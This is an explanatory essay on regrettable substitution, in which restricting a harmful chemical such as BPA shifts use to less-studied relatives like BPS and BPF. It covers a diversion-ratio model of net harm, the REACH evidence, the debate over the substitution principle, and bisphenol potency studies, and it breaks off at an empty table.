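# Regrettable substitution: when regulation shifts use to less-studied alternatives

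## What regrettable substitution is, and how products come under scrutiny

Manufacturers have long used the industrial chemical bisphenol A (BPA) in plastic bottles and the coatings of food cans. After laboratory studies pointed to reproductive and hormonal harm, companies began to sell "BPA-free" goods, but many had replaced BPA with bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative. There was much less safety data on BPS, and later work suggested that it has some of the same effects. Chemists and regulators call this kind of switch a *regrettable substitution*. *A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry* (Sweetman, 2020) describes the switch from BPA to BPS as perhaps the highest-profile case.

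A regrettable substitution is the replacement of a restricted or shunned product by one that turns out to be as harmful or more harmful. That takes three things:

1. Something puts pressure on a product because of its harms.
2. The pressure leads makers or users to move to another product that does the same job.
3. The other product does at least as much harm as the first, for the same job done.

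An episode in English hospitals meets all three, though it did not involve chemicals. After the "mad cow" scandal, regulators feared that reusable instruments for removing tonsils might carry variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, from one patient to the next. That danger remained statistical and unproven, but they moved surgeons to single-use instruments. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) reports several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death before regulators reversed the decision less than a year later.

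A switch counts as regrettable substitution only if it results from pressure against the original product. If BPS had replaced BPA because it was cheaper, the harm to users might have been the same, but the case would not be evidence about the effects of restrictions.

The harm condition is stricter than many published definitions. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) also counts a replacement that "introduces new risks" or shifts the harm from one concern to another. Nearly any replacement could qualify under that wording, since few products have exactly the same faults as their predecessors. The replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, does not meet the harm condition, because CFCs generally warm the climate more per kilogram than the chemicals that replaced them. However,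 a US Government Accountability Office briefing, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2024), gives it as an example of what can go wrong, because some of the substitutes proved to be potent greenhouse gases.

The solvent 1-bromopropane comes closer to meeting it. Firms adopted the solvent in the late 1990s in place of two others known or suspected to cause cancer. Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues (2016) recount in *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* that reports of severe nerve damage among workers appeared within months. The US National Toxicology Program later listed 1-bromopropane as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in humans too, so the switch exposed workers to severe nerve damage without removing the suspected cancer risk.

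The definition doesn't require the replacement to be less studied, although it often is. *Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle*, from the nonprofit Food Packaging Forum, does include the lack of evidence in its definition, applying the term to a change from a substance known to be hazardous to one "not-yet-known" to be. There are two reasons to distinguish less-studied replacements from regrettable ones. First, a data gap, meaning a harm for which nobody has tested a product, is different from a finding of harm, and some thinly tested replacements will turn out well. Second, people sometimes switch to a product whose dangers are thoroughly documented, as when someone who can no longer buy a preferred e-cigarette goes back to smoking.

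### Hindsight and foresight

"Regrettable" can mean that a choice looks bad in hindsight, or that the chooser could have foreseen the harm. Whipple (1985) made this distinction, without using the modern term, in *Redistributing Risk*, an early essay on how safety measures shift risk. Whipple's example of hindsight was the 1976 US swine flu vaccination program, which caused numerous cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and by 1985 appeared to have done more harm than good. When officials made the decision, waiting for more analysis had seemed more dangerous. Whipple argued that in other cases decision makers were apparently ignoring risks that anyone could foresee.

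When a chemical is replaced by a close relative, the harm is often foreseeable, because chemists know that similar structures tend to behave similarly in the body. In *Regrettable for whom?*, Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025) object to the term "regrettable substitution" for this reason and prefer "detrimental substitution". They used interviews, newspaper articles, lawsuits, and regulatory and industry documents to examine how manufacturers of fluorinated plastics replaced one persistent chemical, PFOA, with others known as GenX. They argue that "regrettable" suggests an unfortunate and unintended outcome, and so makes deliberate industrial choices sound like accidents. In their account, the switch was the foreseeable result of pressure for growth, legal loopholes and regulators' reticence, and it favored industry at the public's expense.

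The objection is strong for a case like that one, but weaker against the term in general, because a foreseeable result need not be intended and different parties can foresee different things. *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution*, by Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, also takes fluorinated chemicals as its case, and its title refers to unintended effects of regulation. Both accounts can be true, because a manufacturer may be well placed to predict an outcome that the regulator never wanted. Defining the term by outcome leaves motive to be settled by the evidence in each case.

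The difference matters most when choosing a remedy. More testing helps against harms nobody could have predicted, but much less where a firm had good reason to expect a problem and little incentive to look for it.

### Three neighboring ideas

In a *rebound effect*, people respond to a safer or more efficient product by using more of it or by taking less care. Whipple calls the second response offsetting behavior and cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who found that accidental poisonings rose along with the use of child-resistant packaging, perhaps because the caps made parents less careful. If so, the safety measure backfired without anyone switching to a different product.

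*Production moving abroad* also leaves the product unchanged, but it changes where the product is made and who lives near the factories. When one country imposes tough rules on a manufacturing sector, factories elsewhere may make the same goods under weaker rules. Lofstedt and Schlag describe the risk as "exported" and say the total risk sometimes increases.

The broadest of the three is the *risk-risk tradeoff*, in which an effort to reduce one risk raises another. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, calls the first the target risk and the other the countervailing risk, and lists hazardous substitutes after a ban as only one example among many. Another is passenger-side airbags, which by early 1997 had saved 164 lives in the United States and killed 32 children. This tradeoff involved no replacement product, and on those numbers it was still a net gain in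 lives. In a regrettable substitution, the replacement is by definition no improvement for the people who switch to it. Wiener also warns that some claimed tradeoffs are "no doubt exaggerated", and thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm.

### Hazard, exposure and the burden of proof

Whether one product is worse than another depends on exposure as well as toxicity. *Hazard* is the harm a thing can do, *exposure* is how much of it reaches someone, and *risk* is the chance and size of the harm that results from the two. A drum of acid is a serious hazard, but it poses little risk while it is locked in a storeroom. A substitution can change both hazard and exposure. If harm is proportional to dose, a replacement that is half as toxic as the original but reaches people in three times the quantity does 50% more harm.

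Regulators disagree about whether to act on hazard or risk. Lofstedt and Schlag describe two Swedish agencies that could not agree on how to regulate chemicals, because the food agency wanted to analyze risk and the chemicals agency preferred to classify by hazard. Classifying by hazard has a practical advantage because, as Sweetman notes, judging risk also requires detailed knowledge of how people use a substance and where it goes afterwards. That knowledge may not exist yet for a new replacement.

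Regulators can examine a product before or after it goes on sale. *Premarket review* requires a regulator to examine or approve a product before its maker sells or releases it. Under *postmarket control*, the maker can sell first, and the regulator steps in if evidence of harm builds up. Whoever carries the *burden of proof* must supply the evidence, and loses if it is missing. A strict premarket system places this burden on the maker, who can't sell the product without data, while postmarket control usually places it on the regulator, so sales continue when data are missing.

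In the United States, producers of drugs and pesticides must give the government enough information to demonstrate safety, as the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, pointed out in testimony. Most other chemicals are not subject to this requirement. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* stated in 2007 that the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to demonstrate that a chemical poses a risk before regulating it. A 2016 reform left that broadly true for chemicals already in use. The EU's REACH regulation requires companies to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies also have a general duty to ensure that the substance poses no risk or to identify measures for handling it safely.

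The contrast is less sharp in practice. Food Packaging Forum cites a 2022 analysis by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, which found that the EU takes about 20 years to ban a hazardous chemical. REACH requires companies to produce the data, but authorities still have to build the case for removing a chemical. The amount of proof required also matters. EDF's *The Toxic Substances Control Act is working* (2026) criticizes a proposal under which the EPA would have to show that an unreasonable risk from a new chemical is more likely than not to occur.

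Postmarket control also means that the regulator eventually acts after evidence has accumulated against a product in wide use. The replacement is then presumed safe, as the old product had been.

### Pressure without a law

Much of the pressure on products comes from sources other than regulation. Consumer worry, along with regulation, pushed companies away from BPA, and the "BPA-free" label used to reassure consumers needs no regulatory approval in the United States, according to GAO. American manufacturers stopped making PBDEs, a family of flame retardants, under a voluntary agreement with the government, according to the consensus statement of Project TENDR, an alliance of scientists, health professionals and advocates. Lawsuits can also create pressure. Whipple observed in 1985 that fear of liability and licensing costs were making companies unwilling to produce some vaccines whose benefits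 clearly exceeded their risks, including whooping cough vaccine.

Companies also drop products voluntarily, so regulation is not always to blame for a regrettable substitution. A retailer who drops a product after bad press may never compare it with the alternatives, and no agency has to approve the choice. Voluntary action can also be careful. Mongabay, a news outlet, reported in March 2026 that IKEA and the shoe company Keen had removed the whole family of fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS from their textiles before state laws required it. Anna Reade of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said the companies wanted to avoid going "from one thing to the next".

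### Where the displaced use goes

People who give up a product can switch to a closely related one, a different technology, an older product or an unauthorized supplier. They can also go without a replacement.

Manufacturers tend to favor a close relative of the restricted chemical because it can serve as a *drop-in substitute*, which does the same job in the same product or process with little redesign. Its similarity is also a reason to suspect that it causes the same harms, though sometimes it doesn't. In 1964, detergent makers introduced linear alkylbenzene sulfonates to replace the branched versions. The linear form breaks down readily in the environment, and Sweetman calls the switch an excellent example of how a minor change in structure can drastically reduce a chemical's impact.

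A different technology may bring a kind of danger that nobody was watching for. Whipple gives the example of farmers who switched to pest-resistant crops partly to escape the regulatory trouble around pesticides. The biochemist Bruce Ames had argued that these strains were high in natural toxins, which can make up several percent of a plant's dry weight. People cannot avoid eating these toxins, he argued, whereas pesticides leave only traces that mostly wash off.

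When the substitute is an older product, lack of information about its hazards is seldom the problem. American regulators held up new coal and nuclear plants over risks that Whipple considered small compared with those of the plants they would displace. Meanwhile, firewood, by virtually all accounts the most hazardous fuel, was among the fastest-growing. The risks were known, but the agencies judged each energy source separately. The case also shows that premarket review can shift use without removing anything from sale, because blocking a new product keeps people using whatever it would have replaced.

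An unauthorized supplier illegally sells the restricted product or an imitation of it, as bootleggers did with spirits under alcohol prohibition. Buyers may think they are getting the same product as before, but the regulator can no longer set standards for it or find out what it contains.

Sometimes a product turns out to be unnecessary. Household soap with antimicrobial additives cleans hands no better than plain soap, so the additives can be dropped without a replacement. After California rewrote its furniture fire-safety rules in 2013, manufacturers could meet them with less flammable fabrics and barrier layers instead of flame-retardant chemicals.

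One restriction can have several of these effects at once. Some users may switch to a worse product while others stop altogether, so a rule can cause a regrettable substitution and still reduce total harm.

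## When a restriction raises total harm: the calculation and the evidence on how often

Whether a restriction lowers total harm depends on how much of the lost use moves elsewhere and on how harmful the new products are. Suppose a restriction removes an amount of use Q, and each unit of that use did harm h. The harm removed is Q × h. Part of the use then moves to substitutes. The *diversion ratio*, d, is the share of the lost use that goes to a given substitute. The *relative harm*, r, is the harm of that substitute divided by the harm of the restricted product, for the same job done. Each substitute therefore adds back harm of Q × h × d × r, and the net effect is:

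change in harm = Q × h × (sum of d × r − 1)

Total harm falls only if the sum is below 1.

With a single substitute, d = 0.8 and r = 1 mean that four-fifths of the use moves to something equally harmful and the rest disappears. Total harm falls by 20%, even though the switch counts as a regrettable substitution. The restriction breaks even at r = 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, the break-even point is r = 1/d. If everyone switches, a substitute that is even slightly worse raises total harm, but if half the use disappears, the substitute has to be more than twice as harmful to do so.

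When there are several substitutes, it can be hard to tell from any one of them whether total harm rises. Suppose half of the use shifts to a product with r = 0.5, a fifth shifts to one with r = 3, and the rest stops. Total harm is then 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 of its original level, a fall of 15%, even though one user in five now has a product three times as harmful.

The ratio r compares harm "for the same job done" because a weaker substitute is needed in larger amounts. If it does 40% less harm per kilogram but the job takes twice as many kilograms, r is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Harm also depends on the conditions of use. Antonsson (1995), in *Substitution of dangerous chemicals*, noted that firms had chosen replacements mainly by the toxicity of the pure compound, a rationale "that may be open to question", and instead studied the products in use in a production system. A substitute can also cause a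 different kind of harm from the original. For example, a replacement for a carcinogen can pass every cancer test and still damage nerves. Dosunmu and colleagues warn against testing a substitute only for the hazard that raised concern about the original.

The users who stop in these examples avoid the product's harm but also lose its benefits, which the formula leaves out. If a hospital stops using a disinfectant and infections rise, the formula counts the fall in chemical harm but not the infections. A restriction that reduces the calculated harm can therefore still leave people worse off overall.

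A single r also combines different injuries to different people into one number. The standard treatment of this problem is John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, which classifies the side effects of risk reduction by whether the new risk is the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. A new risk to the same people is a *risk offset* if it is the same type and a *risk substitution* if it is a different type. A new risk to other people is a *risk transfer* if it is the same type and a *risk transformation* if it is a different type. Offsets are fairly easy to score, but for the others someone has to decide how many cases of nerve damage equal one cancer, or whether a factory worker's risk should count the same as a consumer's. Graham and Wiener wanted officials to make those comparisons openly and to look for options that reduce both risks. They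 argued that officials tend to overlook the second risk because agencies have narrow mandates and the people it would affect often have no say in the decision.

### Estimating the harm of an untested substitute

Regulators often have to act before anyone has tested the substitute, so they need some way to estimate r. One approach uses the average hazard of comparable products and the substitute's resemblance to the restricted one. Put the average hazard at 1, and suppose the studied product scores 3. Let resemblance run from 0, for products whose hazards are unrelated, to 1, for products whose hazards always match. Then:

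expected hazard = 1 + resemblance × (3 − 1)

A close relative with resemblance 0.8 has an expected score of 2.6. An unrelated product has an expected score of 1.

This is regression to the mean. Regulators restricted the studied product because it was unusually harmful, and a substitute shares that harmfulness only to the extent that it resembles the original. A close relative has an expected r of 2.6/3, or about 0.87, so even it should be a slight improvement on average. A lack of data alone is no reason to expect a substitute to be worse than a product that tests have shown to be harmful.

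If hazard scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, individual relatives would scatter around the average of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. About one in four would score above 3, so about one switch in four would be regrettable. But with d = 0.8, total harm rises only if the relative scores above 3.75, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

These reassuring figures assume that users pick at random from a pool with an average hazard of 1, but users need a substitute that does the same job, and the property that does the job may also cause the harm. An insecticide has to be toxic to insects, and a coating that resists heat and grease may also resist breaking down in the environment. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* notes that similar function and similar toxicity often occur together in close relatives. The average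 hazard should therefore be taken only over products that can do the job. If that average is 2 instead of 1, the expected score of the relative rises to 2.8. If users also need 20% more of it, the effective score is 3.36, which is worse than the original.

| Substitute | Expected score for the same job | Expected r | Expected change in total harm (d = 0.8) | Chance that total harm rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
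| Unrelated product | 1.0 | 0.33 | −73% | 0.3% |
| Close relative | 2.6 | 0.87 | −31% | 3% |
| Close relative, average for the function is 2 | 2.8 | 0.93 | −25% | 6% |
| The same, with 20% more needed | 3.36 | 1.12 | −10% | 29% |

In this invented example, two modest adjustments raise the chance of a backfire from 3% to 29%. A high diversion ratio increases the risk further. High diversion and shared hazards tend to occur together, because a drop-in substitute's similarity to the original makes it both easy to switch to and likely to have the same hazards. If all use moved to the product in the last row, expected harm would rise by 12%.

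*REACH authorisation and the substitution of hazardous chemicals* reports on a survey of firms that cleaned metal parts with trichloroethylene, a carcinogenic solvent. Most of them switched to perchloroethylene, which is chemically similar and let them keep their machines and routines at low cost. Europe classifies perchloroethylene as a suspected rather than proven carcinogen, so on present knowledge r is probably below 1. The paper still describes the improvement as "fairly limited", particularly because less hazardous alternatives had long been on the market.

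### When the verdict changes later

Estimates of r are provisional, so it matters how soon somebody can correct a bad one. Suppose a substitute has an 80% chance of r = 0.5 and a 20% chance of r = 3, and that everyone switches to it. The expected r is 1, so the restriction appears to achieve nothing. Now suppose that, if the substitute is bad, researchers find out after five years of a twenty-year period, and users move on to something with r = 0.5. The average r over the twenty years in the bad case drops from 3 to about 1.1. The expected r across both cases drops to about 0.63, which means the restriction now cuts expected harm by more than a third.

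That gain disappears if the harm is slow to appear or irreversible. Workers' nerve damage from 1-bromopropane came to light within months. GAO's *Substitution of Hazardous Chemicals* (2024) notes that the effects of other chemicals may not become apparent for years, and decades of study have not produced a consensus on whether BPA is safe at the levels people encounter. If a substance persists in soil and water, exposure continues long after sales end. Irreversible harm from the original product also builds up while regulators wait to learn more, so irreversibility is a reason for extra caution about whichever of the two products persists longer.

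Later research can also make a substitution look worse than it first did. Manufacturers use DINCH in place of phthalates in food packaging, toys and medical devices. Phthalates are the most common family of *plasticizers*, chemicals that make plastics such as PVC flexible. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* describes cell studies in which the compounds that the body makes from DINCH activated human hormone receptors. These findings are a reason to revise DINCH's r upward, though they don't establish harm in people or show that DINCH is worse than the phthalates.

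### How often it happens

There is no reliable figure for how often restrictions backfire. Slunge, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *The implementation of the substitution principle in European chemical legislation*, refer to "numerous instances" of regrettable substitution and cite documented cases among solvents, phthalates, bisphenols, flame retardants and CFCs. Calculating a rate would require a count of all substitutions, good and bad, and Slunge and colleagues could not even find public data on the volumes of hazardous chemicals used in Europe. Dosunmu and colleagues' interviews with 31 specialists can suggest causes but can't measure frequency.

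More informative studies begin with a set of regulated chemicals and follow their use over time. Most concern the EU's *substances of very high concern*, a legal category that includes carcinogens and chemicals that persist and build up in living things. The EU places some of them on an Authorisation List, after which firms need permission for each use. According to the European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation*, the registered volume of listed substances fell by 45% between 2010 and 2021, or by 20% if the count for each substance starts when the permission requirement took effect. The agency adds that the totals alone cannot establish a causal link. ECHA's *Further evidence that REACH authorisation cuts SVHC uses* (2021) uses Swedish company records and estimates that firms' average annual use had fallen by about 40% five years after listing.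 ECHA's parallel analysis of industrial emissions was less conclusive.

In *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP*, Christensen, Schwöppe and Dyekjær (2019) compared the timing of EU action on 43 listed substances and groups with the tonnages that companies reported to product registers in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. They concluded that regulation had considerably reduced tonnages, but warned against drawing overly firm conclusions from uncertain data. They also noted that the effect may be stronger in Nordic countries, which have a long history of replacing hazardous substances.

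All of this evidence is about Q and leaves d and r unknown. It shows that restrictions remove a good deal of the use they target, which matters because a rule that removed none could do neither good nor harm through substitution.

In *Impact of European chemicals regulation on the industrial use of plasticizers*, Sackmann, Reemtsma and colleagues (2018) tracked industrial chemical use in Scandinavia from 2000 to 2014. In Sweden, the use of ten substances of very high concern fell by about 90%, compared with only 20% for a control group of unregulated substances. This difference makes it hard to attribute the drop to a general decline in industry, although the comparison would overstate the effect of regulation if some of the lost use moved to chemicals in the control group. Among 23 heavily used plasticizers, the use of regulated phthalates declined while the use of non-phthalates grew. A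 first comparison of their hazardous properties indicated that the total hazard had fallen drastically for both human health and the environment. Sackmann and colleagues found some regrettable substitution, but not enough to cancel the gains. In the terms used here, the sum of d × r was well below 1 even though r was high for some of the substitutes.

A hazard comparison weighs how dangerous the chemicals are and how much of them industry uses, but it doesn't measure how much reaches people. It is also limited by what people have tested. *Global environmental and toxicological data of emerging plasticizers* (2024) reports a lack of scientific data on most newer plasticizers, and a chemical with no recorded hazards can easily be mistaken for a safe one.

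*Diverging trends of plasticizers (phthalates and non-phthalates) in indoor and freshwater environments* (Nagorka, Birmili and colleagues, 2022) compared levels of 19 plasticizers in dust from German homes (about 600 per survey, in 2003–06 and 2014–17) and in particles from German rivers (in 2005 and 2017). Low-molecular-weight phthalates, the group that includes those the EU had restricted, fell from 80% to 31% of the plasticizer in house dust and from 48% to 28% in the river particles. The average total plasticizer content of the dust hardly changed, from 1,194 micrograms per gram in the first survey to 1,208 in the second.

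Read simply, that means a diversion ratio close to 1, so even a slightly more harmful substitute could raise total harm. This reading may overstate the ratio, because demand for soft PVC was growing and total levels might have risen without the restrictions. Either way, the outcome depends on r, which appears to have differed between homes and rivers. In the rivers, but not in the homes, the mix shifted significantly toward plasticizers with potentially hazardous properties. One of them, DPHP, rose from 1% of the river total to 13%. European regulators had identified DPHP and another substitute, TOTM, as potential hormone disruptors or as potentially persistent and toxic. In Graham and Wiener's scheme, this would be closer to a risk transformation than an offset, because part of the burden moved from people at home to life in the rivers.

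The German and Scandinavian results are compatible, because overall hazard can fall a lot while a new problem appears in one part of the environment. But both studies cover a single function, in a part of Europe where regulators are active, so they are weak evidence about insecticides or consumer products.

The better-known evidence has a different problem, selection bias, because researchers and journalists tend to write about substitutions that went wrong. The 1964 change in detergent chemistry succeeded on a huge scale, but few people outside the field have heard of it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 substitutions turn out badly, and the published literature covers all 50 failures but only ten of the successes. A reader of that literature would put the failure rate at 83% (50 of 60 cases) when it is really 5%.

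Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because a harmful substitute is not counted as a failure if nobody has tested it. Slunge and colleagues report that for about 90% of the substances registered under REACH, authorities have not reached a final conclusion on whether they are of very high concern or need regulation, and that often even basic data are missing. Qadeer, Kirsten and colleagues (2022), in *Alternative Plasticizers As Emerging Global Environmental and Health Threat*, note that about 30,000 chemicals could serve as plasticizers. Nagorka and colleagues put the number in commercial use at about 50, so untested candidates will not run out soon. The famous cases could therefore overstate or understate the failure rate, and adding more of them would not show which.

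### The dispute over the substitution principle

European chemical law nevertheless encourages switching as a general policy. Under the *substitution principle*, users should replace hazardous substances with less hazardous ones, or get the same function from a different technology or way of working. In 2013 Ragnar Löfstedt, the risk researcher who later co-wrote the account of the tonsil instruments, critiqued this principle in *The substitution principle in chemical regulation*. He drew on 90 interviews with leading policy-makers, mostly about Europe, especially Scandinavia, and found surprisingly little research on the principle and no clear consensus on how to apply it.

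Medical Xpress' *More research needed into substitution principle* (2013) reports that Löfstedt called the principle a "blunt and imprecise regulatory instrument". One of his examples was the removal of BPA from Canadian baby bottles based on small and incomplete studies. He wanted to keep the principle but have regulators drop numerical targets for listing substances of very high concern, decide case by case, and compare the risks of the old and new chemicals before ordering a switch.

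Several replies in the *Journal of Risk Research* accepted much of this. Abelkop and Graham (2014), in *Principles and tools of chemical regulation*, argued that substitution is one tool among several, and the right one when its benefits, relative to its costs and risks, compare well with those of the next-best measure. This extends the argument of *Risk vs. Risk*, which Graham co-wrote, by including safer ways of handling the original chemical in the comparison as well as rival chemicals. *Comment on Löfstedt's 'The substitution principle in chemical regulation'* (2014) was more skeptical, arguing that the outcome of an intervention is very hard to predict and that people disagree about what counts as an improvement. Girling (2014), in *Commentary on the Löfstedt substitution paper*, pointed out that substitution was already business practice, not an invention of "Brussels bureaucrats",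 but agreed that it works only under certain conditions and with sound science.

Defenders of the substitution principle had already answered part of this criticism in 2011, when Sven Ove Hansson, Linda Molander and Christina Rudén proposed a new definition. Under it, a replacement should go ahead if the best available evidence indicates that it can reduce risks to health and the environment, and that evidence need not include numerical risk estimates. A regrettable substitution therefore misapplies the principle, because it fails to reduce risk. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the principle recommends harmful substitutions, but it doesn't help an official who can't yet tell which substitutions are harmful.

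Hansson and Rudén also co-wrote an earlier defense of precaution in general, *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002). In response to the claim that precaution increases risk-taking, they argued that it does so only when decision makers frame the problem too narrowly, and that other decision rules fail in the same way. Regrettable substitution fits that description well, because an official who looks only at the restricted product in effect sets d × r to zero, and no decision rule, precautionary or not, gives good results with that input.

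The remaining disagreement is about what to do when r is uncertain and finding out takes time. Löfstedt's comparisons would catch some bad switches, but the original product keeps doing harm while regulators compare. In the example with a close relative, where the restriction had an expected benefit of 31%, each year of delay gives up the expected prevention of nearly a third of a year's harm to guard against a 3% chance of a backfire. With the less favorable numbers, a 10% benefit and a 29% chance of a backfire, a year spent on comparison looks much more worthwhile. This supports deciding case by case, but it doesn't show that regulators usually act too quickly. Slunge and colleagues found that substitution in Europe had moved more slowly than expected. Hazardous substances stayed on the market mainly because nobody had identified a safer chemical or given enough thought to non-chemical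 alternatives, and the rules gave companies little incentive to look.

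## Replacement by a close chemical relative: bisphenol A, BPS and BPF

Bisphenols consist of two phenol rings joined by a short bridge, and each ring carries a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom). BPA, BPS and bisphenol F (BPF) differ only in the bridge. Manufacturers combine phenol with acetone to make BPA, with sulfur trioxide to make BPS and with formaldehyde to make BPF.

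According to *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* (Rogers, 2021), people encounter BPA mainly in three kinds of product. BPA molecules linked into long chains form polycarbonate, the hard plastic of many water bottles. Epoxy resins made from BPA line food and drink cans and keep the metal from corroding. Most receipts are printed on thermal paper, where unbound BPA acts as a color developer, reacting with a dye when the printer heats the paper.

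BPS and BPF can replace BPA in many of these uses because they have the same two hydroxyl groups, which form the links in the resins and develop the dye. Food Packaging Forum's *Alternatives to BPA are mostly not safer, scientists find* explains that this makes them drop-in substitutes. BPF went mainly into epoxy coatings and BPS into thermal paper, some of it sold as "BPA-free paper". BPS also tolerates heat better than BPA, so makers expected less of it to leach into food. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* (Thoene, Dzika and colleagues, 2020) is otherwise severely critical of the switch, but it calls that assumption "not unreasonable".

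The hydroxyl groups also help bisphenols fit the estrogen receptors, proteins that switch genes on when the hormone estradiol binds to them. BPA activates these receptors only weakly. In the cell test used in *Beyond Estrogenicity* (Srebny, Henneberger and colleagues, 2025), it took nearly 19,000 times as much BPA as estradiol to produce the same small response. BPA also acts on receptors at the cell surface, and Rogers argues that some cell types respond there at concentrations people actually encounter. A version of BPS with one hydroxyl group moved is roughly ten times less potent than BPS itself, so the position of these groups matters too. A chemist looking for a drop-in substitute would want to keep this feature of the molecule, even though it contributes to estrogenic activity.

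### Bans, labels and market pressure

The first legal restrictions on BPA were meant to protect babies. Canada assessed BPA in food packaging in 2008 and concluded that dietary exposure was not expected to harm anyone, including newborns. It still recommended keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable and moved that year to prohibit BPA in baby bottles. The EU banned polycarbonate baby bottles made with BPA after a scientific opinion in 2010. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its authorization for BPA in baby bottles in 2012, after manufacturers had abandoned that use.

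These rules did not cover cans, receipts or most food containers. For those products, the pressure came largely from consumers, and companies responded with the "BPA-free" label. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* (Morales-Grahl, Hilz and Gore, 2024) calls the label deceptive because it doesn't disclose what replaced BPA.

Broader restrictions came later. A 2016 EU regulation limited BPA in thermal paper to less than 0.02% by weight from January 2020. In December 2024 the EU banned BPA and other hazardous bisphenols in food-contact materials generally, and Switzerland banned BPA in these materials in July 2025. BPS was already widespread by then. The share of urine samples from American volunteers with detectable BPS grew between 2000 and 2014, when few US laws restricted BPA outside baby products. In the United States, at least, market pressure explains more of the switch than regulation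 does.

### How potent the substitutes are

The first systematic comparison appeared after the substitutes were in common use. In *Bisphenol S and F*, Rochester and Bolden (2015) searched the literature up to June 2014 and found 32 relevant studies, of which 25 were only in vitro (in cells or test tubes) and seven involved live animals. An earlier study had tested the urine of 100 American adults and found BPS in 78% of them and BPF in 55%.

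Seventeen of the studies tested a substitute alongside BPA in the same assay, so Rochester and Bolden could compare potencies directly. With BPA set at 1, the average estrogenic potency was 1.07 for BPF and 0.32 for BPS. Individual results ranged from 0.10 to 4.83 for BPF and from 0.01 to 0.90 for BPS.

They concluded that both substitutes are "as hormonally active as BPA". The averages support that for BPF, but the conclusion is generous for BPS, whose average potency was about a third of BPA's. It also relies on two experiments by the same pair of researchers, in which BPS matched or exceeded estradiol at cell-surface receptors. The animal studies confirmed that the activity also occurs outside cell cultures. Injected BPS made the uteruses of young rats grow, a standard sign of estrogen exposure, and zebrafish kept in water containing BPS laid fewer eggs.

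Srebny and colleagues widened the comparison to 26 alternatives and six cell assays. Nineteen of the 26 activated the estrogen receptor. The most potent, BP-MIBK, was 26 times as potent as BPA and differs from BPA only by a small addition at the bridge. BPS was about a quarter as potent as BPA and BPF about a third, although at high concentrations both could produce a stronger maximum response from the receptor than BPA.

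The alternatives that did not activate the estrogen receptor often caused other problems. Many strongly activated PPARγ, a receptor that is involved in forming fat cells and that BPA does not affect. Others, including BPS, disturbed the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. A manufacturer that screened candidates only for estrogen receptor activation, BPA's best-known problem, would have passed several of these.

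One candidate, TMCD, showed no specific activity in any of the assays. It is a building block for a different plastic, so it cannot directly replace BPA in existing products, and it cannot develop the dye in receipts. Every alternative suited to receipts was active in at least one assay. Plastics made with TMCD would still need testing, because they contain other ingredients that may leach out.

Srebny and colleagues call many of the alternatives regrettable substitutes. That description is well supported as a statement about hazard. However, their overall score counts how many kinds of specific activity a chemical shows without weighting each by how serious it would be in a person, and it does not account for exposure.

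Two studies from 2026 test how reliable such rankings are. Part of any chemical added to a cell culture sticks to proteins in the liquid and never reaches the cells. Henneberger, Bardehly and colleagues corrected for this in *In Vitro Exposure Assessment Improves Hazard Ranking of Bisphenol A Alternatives* (2026). The correction raised the relative potency of one alternative, BPAF, 147-fold but hardly changed the estrogen results for BPS and BPF.

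In *An Integrated Approach Combining Regulatory Tests in tg(cyp19a1b:GFP) Zebrafish Embryos*, Geffroy, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested ten substitutes in whole zebrafish embryos engineered to produce a fluorescent protein in the brain when an estrogen-responsive gene switches on. Nine of the ten were estrogenic, most of them more so than BPA. BPS and BPF were less lethal than BPA. The concentration that killed half the embryos within four days was 14 milligrams per liter for BPA and 35 for BPF, and BPS was not lethal even at 400. Judged by lethality and the cell tests, BPS looks like a modest improvement on BPA, but results from the cell tests conflict on whether BPF is any less estrogenic.

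### How much reaches the blood

BPS loses that apparent advantage once we consider how the body processes the two chemicals. When someone swallows BPA, the gut wall and the liver attach a sugar-like molecule to nearly all of it before it reaches the general circulation. The resulting compound does not activate estrogen receptors, and the kidneys remove it quickly. *Oral Systemic Bioavailability of Bisphenol A and Bisphenol S in Pigs* (Gayrard, Lacroix and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same happens to BPS. The researchers chose piglets because a pig's digestive tract resembles a human's. They gave the piglets each chemical by stomach tube and by injection into a vein, and tracked the active and inactivated forms in blood and urine.

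Only 0.5% of the swallowed BPA reached the general circulation in active form, compared with 57% of the BPS. BPS also left the blood more slowly. For equal oral doses, the piglets' total blood exposure to the active chemical was about 250 times higher with BPS than with BPA. *Comparison of toxicokinetic properties of eleven analogues of bisphenol A in pig*, a later study by the same group (Gely, Lacroix and colleagues), put the ratio at about 150 for BPS and between 7 and 20 for a set of alternatives that includes BPF.

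Multiplying these ratios by the potencies from Rochester and Bolden gives a rough figure for estrogenic activity in the blood per unit swallowed:

| Chemical | Average potency in cells (BPA = 1) | Blood exposure for an equal oral dose (BPA = 1) | Estrogenic activity in blood (BPA = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
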